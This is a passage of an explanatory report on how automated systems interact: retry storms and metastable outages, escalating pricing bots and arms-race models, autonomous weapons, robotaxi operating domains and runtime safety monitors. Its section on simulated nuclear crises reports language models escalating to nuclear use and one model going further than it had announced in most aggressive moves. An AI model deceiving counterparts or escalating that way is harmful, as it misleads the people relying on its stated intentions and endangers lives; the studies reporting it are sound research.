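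The regulations exempt chargers from jitter when they provide certain balancing services to the grid, including fast frequency response, which helps to correct a sudden imbalance. The average delay of five minutes would make that service useless. Chargers that must respond quickly therefore need droop or a limit on how many respond, instead of jitter. The regulations also let owners cancel the delay, so the ten-minute spread is only a default.

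### A restart that overloaded a database

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows what can happen when machines recover from a fault together. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within quota. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads, and copies spread worldwide within seconds. The blank fields triggered a bug that crashed Service Control in every region.

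Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty part of the program within 40. Smaller regions then recovered. In some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. Google attributed this to a lack of randomised back-off, which means waiting longer, and for a random time, after each failed attempt. In us-central1, engineers had to limit how fast copies could restart and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Knock-on effects on some products lasted until after 6 p.m., according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

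Machines can also overload a healthy system by moving to it at the same time. In October 2026, a data centre in Britain lost power, and programs running there switched automatically to neighbouring sites. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the sudden demand used up the computing capacity at those sites and delayed the database switchovers meant to protect customers. When the failed site was ready, engineers returned its traffic gradually.

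### Back-off with jitter

A program that needs a failed service usually tries again. Exponential back-off with jitter sets its waiting time as follows:

1. After the first failure, the program waits for a random time between zero and one second.
2. After each further failure, it doubles the upper limit and draws a new random time.
3. Once the limit reaches a set maximum, the program stops doubling it, and after a set number of failures it gives up or reports the problem.

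Programs that double their wait without randomising it stay synchronised. Suppose 1,000 programs fail at the same instant and the service stays down. The table compares a fixed wait, equal to the limit, with a random one.

| Retry | Limit on the wait | Fixed wait: retries in one instant | Random wait: highest average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 second | 1,000 | 1,000 a second |
| Second | 2 seconds | 1,000 | 500 a second |
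| Third | 4 seconds | 1,000 | 250 a second |
| Fourth | 8 seconds | 1,000 | 125 a second |

If machines double their waits without jitter, the bursts come further apart but stay the same size. Jitter varies each machine's wait at random, which spreads each burst over time, and doubling the waits then lowers the rate of actions.

Exponential back-off slows recovery for programs that have already failed several times. If waits start at one second and double after each failure, without random variation or a maximum, a program that fails ten times has waited 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes. *RetryGuard* (2025), an analysis of retries in cloud software, derives the same pattern for overloaded services, where back-off makes the expected lifetime of a request grow exponentially with the number of retries allowed.

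### How retries multiply

Most requests pass through several layers of software. An app may call a booking service, which calls a storage service, which calls a database. If each of these three callers tries four times before giving up, one tap can send the database 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests, because no layer counts the attempts made by the others.

AI agents can add another layer of retries. Xing and Lin recommend that agents check the result of each step and suggest that they may repeat a step when they find an inconsistency. If an agent tries a step four times, and the underlying software makes 64 attempts each time, the database could receive 256 attempts.

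The simplest remedy is to allow retries at only one layer, which reduces the 64 attempts to four. A retry budget can reduce the load further by limiting a program's retries to a share of its ordinary traffic. With a budget of 10% at each of three layers, the load on the database can rise by a factor of at most 1.1³, or about 1.33, even if every request fails.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

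Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues explain that a trigger, such as a burst of demand or a fault that reduces capacity, first overloads the service. A sustaining effect, such as retries, then creates enough extra work to keep the service overloaded after the trigger ends, so it stays busy but completes almost no useful work.

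*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. A brief fault slows it down, so its clients stop waiting and send each request again, which raises the load to 560 a second. The service now spends much of its time answering requests whose senders have given up, so new requests also time out and generate more retries, which keep the load at 560 after the fault ends.

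If every request fails and its client retries once, the load is twice the original demand, so the service can recover only if that demand falls below 150 requests a second. With three retries per request, demand must fall below 75, and with the 64 attempts per request in the layered example, it must fall below 5.

Bronson and colleagues call a service stable if it recovers from temporary overloads by itself, and vulnerable if it works normally until a trigger causes a metastable failure. In the example with one retry, the service is stable below 150 requests a second and vulnerable between 150 and 300. Above 300, it is overloaded even without a trigger.

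Operators often choose to run systems in the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second and sits behind a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The same reasoning applies to any shared service with a queue, including the staff who answer robotaxis' requests for help.

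### Evidence from real outages

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the study. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs triggered about 45%, and bursts of demand triggered about 35%. Many of the failures lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

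These figures show that metastable failures are a recurring cause of serious outages, but not how common such failures are overall, because companies mainly publish reports on their worst incidents. The reports also often leave out details, so the researchers had to judge whether each failure had a sustaining effect, and they marked several cases as only plausible.

The pattern is older than its name. Huang and colleagues list earlier terms for it, including retry storms and death spirals, and the engineer Marc Brooker (2021) argues that Bronson and colleagues overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of such problems. Designers of fleets outside data centres can therefore borrow methods from those fields.

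### Retry budgets and load shedding

A retry budget prevents overload only if it fits within the service's spare capacity. A service that can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280 has room for about 7% more. A 10% budget would allow a load of 308, which is too much. A 5% budget would keep the load at 294 and let the service recover, but slowly. If 3,000 requests had built up in the queue, clearing them at six a second would take more than eight minutes.

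Load shedding speeds this up. An overloaded service refuses some requests before doing any work on them, so it can answer the rest while their senders are still waiting. It might also discard old requests whose senders have probably given up. Some users get no answer, and the refusals help only if clients back off instead of retrying immediately. Operators reduced load directly, for example by refusing or slowing requests, in more than 55% of the outages Huang and colleagues studied.

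The analysis in *RetryGuard* shows that the retry rate rises very sharply as demand passes capacity, so operators can detect an overload by counting retries over a short period. They may then need to step in, because the service may not recover without help. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue was still full 600 seconds after demand had returned to a lower level.

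Other recent work tries to find vulnerable systems before they fail. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing theory, simulation and imitation services to predict what conditions make a service vulnerable. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, offers a simple model to predict whether a system has metastable states. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) traces the failures to loops among components that would each be stable in isolation, much as a car can be stable behind a steady leader and still amplify waves in traffic. These methods depend on engineers including the right loop in the model. Bronson and colleagues called protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem.

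### Do AI agents built on one model choose alike?

Xing and Lin note that agents' outputs vary between runs of the same task, partly because language models generate text with some randomness. This variation works as jitter only if the model's probabilities are spread across the available times. Suppose 1,000 agents each need a delivery slot, and their shared model selects 9 a.m. with a probability of 80%. Even if each agent chooses independently, an average of 800 will ask for 9 a.m., with a standard deviation of about 13.

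The evidence that models share such preferences is indirect. Kim and colleagues found that different language models often make the same mistakes. Agents built on the same model might agree even more often. But the study used test questions, and it did not measure how often deployed agents choose the same supplier, route or trade, or whether they do so at the same moment.

There is better evidence that such agents can fail together. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud reports that customers received overload errors for almost two hours and that the fault also affected several products built on the models, including a customer-support agent. Google attributed the errors to lost capacity in the filter, not to retries. But during any outage like this, every agent that uses the model has the same reason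 to retry, and they can all resume at the same moment when it ends.

Agents need back-off and retry budgets like any other program. Their operators should draw random delays from an ordinary random-number generator, because a language model asked for a random number may produce some numbers far more often than others. The same generator can choose among delivery slots or suppliers when several are equally good.

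## How do rival automated systems escalate, and what stops them?

An operator that controls every machine in a feedback loop can lower their gain or spread out their actions. When the machines belong to rivals, each owner can change only its own side of the loop and usually can't see the other's software.

Two Amazon booksellers created such a loop in 2011. The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, both offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The Register (2011) credits the discovery to the biologist Michael Eisen, who tracked the prices.

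Each seller's pricing rule probably made sense on its own. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath's program kept its copy slightly cheaper than its rival's. Eisen presumed that bordeebook charged more because it did not have the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order.

The gain around the loop was the product of the two multipliers:

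0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. When Eisen's laboratory first looked, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54, according to Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011). Ten more rounds at the same rate account for the peak of $23,698,655.93. The price reached that peak on 18 April and fell only when profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

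A price cap would have limited the escalation. If profnath's program had never charged more than $100, its price would have stopped there and bordeebook's would have stopped at about $127, even though bordeebook had no cap. But the prices would have stayed at those levels.

Damping requires the product of the two sellers' multipliers to be below 1. Multipliers alone would then push both prices towards zero, so at least one seller must also add a fixed amount. Suppose bordeebook charges $20 plus half of profnath's price. The product is then about 0.5, and both prices settle near $40. If an error adds $1,000 to a price, about $500 of it remains after one round and about $1 after ten.

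### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, described a similar loop between armed states in 1919:

x′ = ay − mx + g

y′ = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, and x′ and y′ are the rates at which those levels change. The terms ay and bx make each state arm faster when its rival has more weapons. The terms −mx and −ny slow each state's arming as its own weapons become a greater burden. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes a and b as mutual fear, and m and n as internal brakes. The constants g and h represent grievances if positive and goodwill if negative.

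To find out whether a disturbance grows, suppose that both levels deviate slightly from a balance and that the deviations grow at a rate λ. Substituting this into the equations gives

(λ + m)(λ + n) = ab

or λ² + (m + n)λ + (mn − ab) = 0. This equation has two real solutions, which add up to −(m + n) and multiply to mn − ab. Both are negative, so that every disturbance dies away, only if

mn > ab

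The booksellers' rule has the same form. If y stays one unit higher, x eventually rises by a/m, and each unit of x raises y by b/n. The gain around the loop is therefore ab/(mn), which must be below 1 for the escalation to stop.

For a stable case, let a = b = 1, m = n = 2 and g = h = 10, with all rates per year. Both states settle at 10 units. If one suddenly adds 6 units, a year later it is 1.3 units above that level and its rival is 1.0 above. After two years, both are about 0.4 above.

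Swapping the strengths of fear and restraint, so that a = b = 2 and m = n = 1, makes the rivalry unstable. Two states that start with no weapons reach 17 units each after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three. Goodwill may not prevent escalation. With g = h = −10, two states that start with 9 units each disarm completely in 2.3 years, but two that start with 11 each arm without limit.

If machines make every response a thousand times faster, all four coefficients grow by the same factor, which does not change whether the stability condition is met. In this model, speed alone does not make a stable rivalry unstable, but it leaves less time to intervene in an unstable one. If the rates in the unstable example were per second instead of per year, a disturbance would double in about 0.7 seconds.

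The model leaves out much of what determines whether real rivals fight:

- **Deterrence.** More weapons on one side always provoke more on the other, but a real state may back down. It may also attack. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, some states fight at the outset because arming enough to make peace stable would cost too much.
- **Deception.** Each state responds to its rival's true level of armament, whereas real states bluff and hide weapons.
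- **Thresholds.** The levels change smoothly, but a first shot or a first nuclear strike can abruptly change how a rival responds.

Smith adds in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson did not specify exactly what his model's variables measure. Researchers can therefore apply the model widely, but they cannot test it without adding their own interpretation. The model is more useful for explaining how escalation can occur than for predicting a particular war.

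### Could autonomous weapons escalate before leaders can intervene?

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports concern about "flash wars", in which automated forces escalate too quickly for people to stop them. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz explain how this could happen in *AI and International Stability* (2021), from CNAS, another Washington think tank. Their argument depends on several premises.

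Competition can push people out of decisions. If one side's machines respond in seconds and the other side's officers need minutes, the slower side may lose, so both sides may delegate decisions they would rather keep. In a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), Horowitz gives reasons to doubt that this is inevitable. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and militaries want equipment that works. The difficulty of validating AI already slows its adoption by the US military.

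Automated systems make escalation more likely only if they also handle a crisis worse than people would. CNAS gives the example of the order "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human officer can interpret it, but CNAS judged that even the most advanced AI of 2021 could not. Language models now routinely interpret broad instructions, so that judgement is dated. However, they may not do so consistently in a crisis, and many weapons will still run on fixed rules.

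For a conflict to escalate, rivals must misread or amplify each other's actions. Neither side can test its machines against the other's secret software. Even simple programs have interacted in unexpected ways in financial markets, including during the 2010 crash. If an unmanned boat fires, its target may not know whether a commander ordered the shot or the software failed. Human forces also create doubt about whether a shot was ordered, as CNAS acknowledges, but autonomy adds software failure as a possible explanation.

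Finally, for the exchange to escalate, leaders must be unable to stop it. It may end before they can intervene, or they may have lost contact with their machines. Militaries want autonomy partly so that drones can keep operating without a radio link, but a drone without a link cannot receive an order to return.

The replies are strongest for nuclear launch, where leaders have the most reason to keep control. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The replies are weaker for drones and unmanned boats in disputed areas, where each action may seem minor and operators use autonomy partly because they can lose contact with the vehicles.

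Horowitz expects the nuclear risk to depend on whether a state trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to automate its response. He also says militaries have adopted too little AI in nuclear systems for anyone to test either side of the argument.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research organisation RAND, describes a wargame, a simulation in which players make decisions for each side. In this game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their machines' autonomy settings to signal resolve, which suggests that a state might increase its machines' autonomy to intimidate a rival as well as to act faster. RAND calls the work exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is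 plausible but not how likely it is.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since let language models make the decisions themselves. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

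*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced an intended action, which could differ from the one they took. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

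At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession.

The game includes the three things missing from Richardson's equations:

- Deterrence mostly failed. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.
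- Deception was common. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but in 60–70% of its more aggressive moves it went further than it had announced.
- The models treated total nuclear war as a threshold, but they crossed the one before it, the first use of a nuclear weapon, far more readily.

The outcome also depended on which models played each other, just as the gain of a loop depends on both sides. In a 16-turn game about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert.

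Deadlines appeared to change a model's behaviour just as much. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Without a deadline, it lost every game against other models, because they learned that it would not respond strongly when they escalated. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games. However, those games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

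### Why the rates differ so much between studies

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and a nuclear strike in less than 2%.

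Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns and therefore about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games that long would include at least one. The rest of the difference could come from the opponents' moves, the deadlines, the models or the design of the game. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, so their study measures a model's first response but not how two models escalate in response to each other.

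The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An adviser who asks the same question twice might therefore get different recommendations. The average rate of nuclear choices also depended on the country, at 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it does not show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

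In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models play a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. But the rules made a strike an instant victory, which removes most of the reasons a real government would have to hold back.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the goals given to AI players may cause much of the escalation. In their game, AI players acted for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training texts that contain far more about coercion than about de-escalation.

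League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. Repeating an existing game unchanged would not settle the question, because every copy of a model has the same biases.

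These studies give good reason to test a language model's crisis advice under different goals, deadlines and opponents before trusting it. They provide much less evidence about autonomous weapons, many of which do not use language models.

### Limits that one side can set alone

A response ceiling works without the rival's agreement, but it can put whoever adopts it at a disadvantage. In the unstable arms race that starts from zero, if one state never goes above 50 units, its rival stops at 110 because it has nothing further to respond to. The ceiling limits both states but leaves the one that adopted it with less than half of its rival's weapons. A state in that position may fear an attack, so it may find a ceiling harder to accept than a bookseller who is only undercut. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's games without deadlines show how an opponent can exploit restraint that it has learned to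 expect.

Delays slow escalation but do not stop it. They made the grid batteries' swings worse because the batteries were trying to correct an error, whereas rivals in an arms race reinforce each other's moves. If T is the sum of both sides' delays in responding to each other, the growth rate in Richardson's model satisfies

(λ + m)(λ + n) = ab·e^(−λT)

The table applies this to the unstable example, with its rates per minute instead of per year.

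| Who waits one minute before responding | Time for a disturbance to double |
|---|---|
| Both sides | 1.8 minutes |
| One side | 1.3 minutes |
| Neither side | 0.7 minutes |

A delay on either side gives both sides more time, but the side that removes its delay first can act before its rival. If both remove their delays, they lose that time and neither gains a lasting advantage. CNAS calls this competition an "arms race in speed".

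Requiring a person to authorise each step adds a delay and a chance of refusal. The chance of refusal matters more, because a person who approves everything only slows the escalation. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Horowitz warns that a future officer might trust a more impressive system too much to do the same. Human authorisation also requires either a working link to the weapon or a rule that the weapon does not escalate when the link is down.

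States may also see advantages in removing human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want a system that retaliates automatically. CNAS notes that such a system could reduce the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, but a malfunction could start a nuclear war.

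### Limits that need the rival's cooperation

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The United States and China agreed on this in November 2024. These statements are useful, but a state that already intended to keep control gives up little by making one. They also do not cover conventional drones.

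CNAS proposes an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships. States could keep autonomous systems out of certain disputed areas, mark the systems so that others recognise them, or program them never to fire first. A malfunction can still start an exchange between systems programmed never to fire first, so that rule also needs a limit on the size of the response.

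A rival can't inspect a drone's software, but it can see whether the drone enters a forbidden area or fires first, so rules about visible behaviour are easier to check than rules about code. Even so, Lawfare points out that states can lie more easily when a technology reveals little about their plans.

Earlier agreements have a mixed record. The 1972 agreement is credited with reducing the risk of accidental conflict. China and India still clashed on their border in 2020, although both mostly kept to their agreement not to use firearms. Incidents between US and Chinese ships and aircraft continued after agreements in 1998 and 2014. In the First World War, submarines abandoned the old rules for attacking merchant ships because following the rules meant surfacing, which exposed the submarines to attack. A rule on autonomous weapons would face the same problem if following it meant losing a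 battle.

Work on such rules started late. In *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the charity Founders Pledge describes a workshop it funded with a $100,000 grant to CNAS. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined.

Hotlines help leaders explain an accident before a rival treats it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create one in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is too new to have a record. It could help with a fault that develops over hours, but not with an exchange that ends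 before leaders can talk. Containing such a fast exchange requires limits on the systems' responses that are already in force when the incident begins.

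## In what conditions may the machines operate, and what keeps them inside those limits?

An autonomous machine needs limits on the conditions in which it works and on the actions it takes there. For automated vehicles, the permitted conditions are called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the engineering standard SAE J3016, which defines the domain as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for. These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

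A later standard, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), gives manufacturers a common way to describe such a domain. It sorts the conditions under three headings. Scenery covers fixed things such as road types, junctions and surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The standard also distinguishes the conditions a vehicle can handle, called its design domain, from those it may encounter where it will work, called its target operational domain. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. If a car designed for light rain works in a city that sometimes floods, floods are part of its target domain but not its design domain. ISO warns that no practical definition will list everything a real place can contain, so the vehicle needs a fallback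 for when it leaves its design domain.

Approved operating domains vary widely. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists the domains of the three companies that the state had authorised to deploy automated vehicles by March 2025.

| | Mercedes-Benz | Nuro | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways and highways in four regions, and two interstates | Two counties south of San Francisco | Much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles County |
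| Hours | Daytime | Any | Any |
| Weather | No flooded highways, snowstorms, or heavy smoke, dust or fog | Light rain, light to moderate fog | All rain, fog and other conditions |
| Speed | 40 mph | 25–35 mph | Any |

The list doesn't include connectivity, but the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a driverless vehicle to have a communication link to remote staff. The manufacturer must monitor the link continuously and have a redundant network.

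A computer can't check for "light rain" until someone turns it into a number. A measurable domain for a small delivery vehicle might look like this, with invented figures:

- **Roads:** mapped streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, and no standing water deeper than 5 centimetres.
- **Weather:** rainfall below 4 millimetres an hour and visibility of at least 100 metres.
- **Speed:** no more than 35 mph.
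- **Connectivity:** a message from the remote-support centre within the last two seconds.

Waymo's entry in the California list is the broadest and therefore the least informative. Its permit covered all rain, yet the company has since repeatedly suspended service because of floods. A permit sets the outer limit, and an operator can restrict itself to narrower conditions that change from day to day.

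### Detecting the edge of the domain

Safety guidance from the University of York requires a vehicle to detect when it is outside its defined operating conditions and then reach a safe state. ISO 34503 sets no monitoring requirements, so manufacturers have to work out their own. California requires manufacturers to explain how a vehicle identifies weather bad enough to require a stop, and to certify that they designed the vehicle to be incapable of driving itself outside its defined operating conditions.

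Location is the easiest condition to monitor, because the vehicle only has to compare its position with a map. Rain and fog are harder. The vehicle can measure them directly, or it can measure their effect, such as a drop in the range at which its laser scanner can detect objects. To monitor connectivity, the support centre can send the vehicle a short message every second, and the vehicle treats the link as lost if the messages stop for long enough. The vehicle's sensors cannot detect some conditions, such as a flood two streets away, so operators also use weather forecasts, official alerts and reports from other vehicles.

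The vehicle has to react before it reaches the edge. If a condition worsens at a rate r and the vehicle needs a time T to get somewhere safe, the trigger must be set at

trigger = limit − r × T

Suppose a car can cope with 15 centimetres of water, the water is rising by 2 centimetres a minute, and the car needs five minutes to leave the area. It must start to leave when the water is 5 centimetres deep. It should also wait for a clear improvement before it returns, or it could go in and out of service with every small change. Germany's solar inverters wait before reconnecting for the same reason.

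On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and drove on instead of stopping. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

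Waymo narrowed the domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles that same day, using weather-related controls and map changes. These restrictions were an interim remedy, and a month later they took effect too late in Atlanta, where another empty car stopped in deep water during a sudden downpour on 20 May. Waymo told a local station that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a flood warning and that the company's own triggers had not yet taken effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). A trigger that depends on an official warning can't restrict the cars until that warning is issued, however good their software is.

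### One storm, every vehicle

A domain written for a single vehicle only covers vehicles leaving it one at a time. A storm or a blackout can put every vehicle in a city outside its domain within minutes, and the operator then has to deal with them all at once.

Waymo's suspensions differ mainly in how early the company acted. In Atlanta, it removed its cars after one got stuck. It then paused service in four Texas cities because of a forecast, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Including Nashville, Waymo paused service in six cities in May 2026.

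Within a week, Waymo paused its Bay Area service late for one storm and early for the next ones. On 18 November 2026, central San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain, nearly its usual total for November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not suspend service until after 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five cars were stranded on flooded streets. Remote staff needed half an hour to move one of them into the right-hand lane. Before the next storms, Waymo suspended service at 4 a.m. on 23 November and gave no date for resuming it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

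Early pauses are safer but interrupt more service, and some will prove unnecessary. If a pause causes a loss of C and being caught by a flood causes a loss of H, an operator that wants the lowest average loss should pause whenever the chance of a flood exceeds C/H. If H is 20 times C, the threshold is 5%, and no flood will follow about 19 of every 20 pauses made at exactly that threshold. Part of H falls on other people, such as the drivers behind a stranded car, so an operator that counts only its own losses will pause too late.

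A whole fleet also takes longer to withdraw than one car. Waymo had at least 800 robotaxis around San Francisco in late 2025, according to Landymore's *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again*. If depots can admit ten cars a minute, 800 cars need 80 minutes, compared with the five minutes assumed for the single car. With water rising by 2 centimetres a minute, the withdrawal would have to start long before there was any water to measure. A large fleet must therefore act on forecasts, even if each car has excellent sensors.

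An operator can also suspend driving in just part of the domain. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways while it improved its software for construction zones and flooded roads, but kept driving on ordinary streets. In November, California's motor-vehicle department barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, and Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state. Californian emergency officials can also order a fleet out of a particular area.

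### Conditions that the fleet itself creates

An operational design domain includes traffic conditions, and each car in a fleet adds to the traffic the others face. After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the city's former transit chief, Jeffrey Tumlin, asked how many autonomous vehicles the streets should hold "by time of day, by geography and weather". None of the approved domains in California's 2025 list includes such a number.

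A limit on density can't work if each car enforces it alone. Suppose a company may have ten cars on a block and already has nine there. If six approaching cars each check the count, all six find room and enter, which puts 15 on the block. If all 15 then notice the excess and leave, the block empties and the cycle can start again. A central dispatcher can prevent this by issuing ten permits for the block and reissuing each one only after a car returns it. But the dispatcher controls only its own fleet, so human drivers and rival robotaxis can still fill the street.

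Remote assistance is another condition that depends on the fleet. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, reproduces the company's account that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion. A car could handle a dark junction if a person replied promptly, but hundreds of cars could not all count on a prompt reply, so the junction was arguably inside each car's domain but outside the fleet's.

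### Runtime assurance step by step

A machine inside its domain can still choose a dangerous action. Engineers can rarely prove that a complex controller, such as a large neural network, will never do so. Runtime assurance instead places a simple, trusted checker between the controller and the machine. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, the following cycle repeats many times a second:

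1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates every state the machine could be in by the next check if it carried out that action, allowing for errors in the sensors.
3. A switching rule accepts the action only if a backup controller could still keep the machine safe from all of those states.
4. If not, the backup takes over. It is much simpler, for example "brake and stay in lane", so engineers can test it thoroughly or prove that it works.
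5. The complex controller regains control only when there is a clear margin, so that the system does not switch rapidly back and forth.

Step 3 checks whether the backup would still work, because a machine can be undamaged but already impossible to save. For example, a car that is 12 metres from a wall and needs 15 metres to stop can no longer stop in time.

The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch, the backup and the sensors that feed them. No error in the complex controller can invalidate that argument, so a company can replace the planning software without redoing it, which suits a fleet that receives frequent updates. However, every car carries the same monitor, so a mistake in the monitor is a common-mode fault.

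Simplex either accepts an action or replaces it. A control barrier can change the action only as much as safety requires. It applies the safety condition of Ames and colleagues, which lets the margin h shrink only at a rate that falls as the limit approaches. In the simplest version, with α a fixed positive number and h′ the rate of change of h, the condition is

h′ ≥ −αh

The margin after a time t is then at least h(0)e^(−αt), where h(0) is the margin at the start. This lower bound approaches zero but never falls below it. At each moment, the filter allows the complex controller's action unless it would break the condition, in which case the filter substitutes the nearest action that would not.

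### The braking case

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but the brakes act only 0.5 seconds after the monitor decides to use them. The distance it needs is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking:

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 metres

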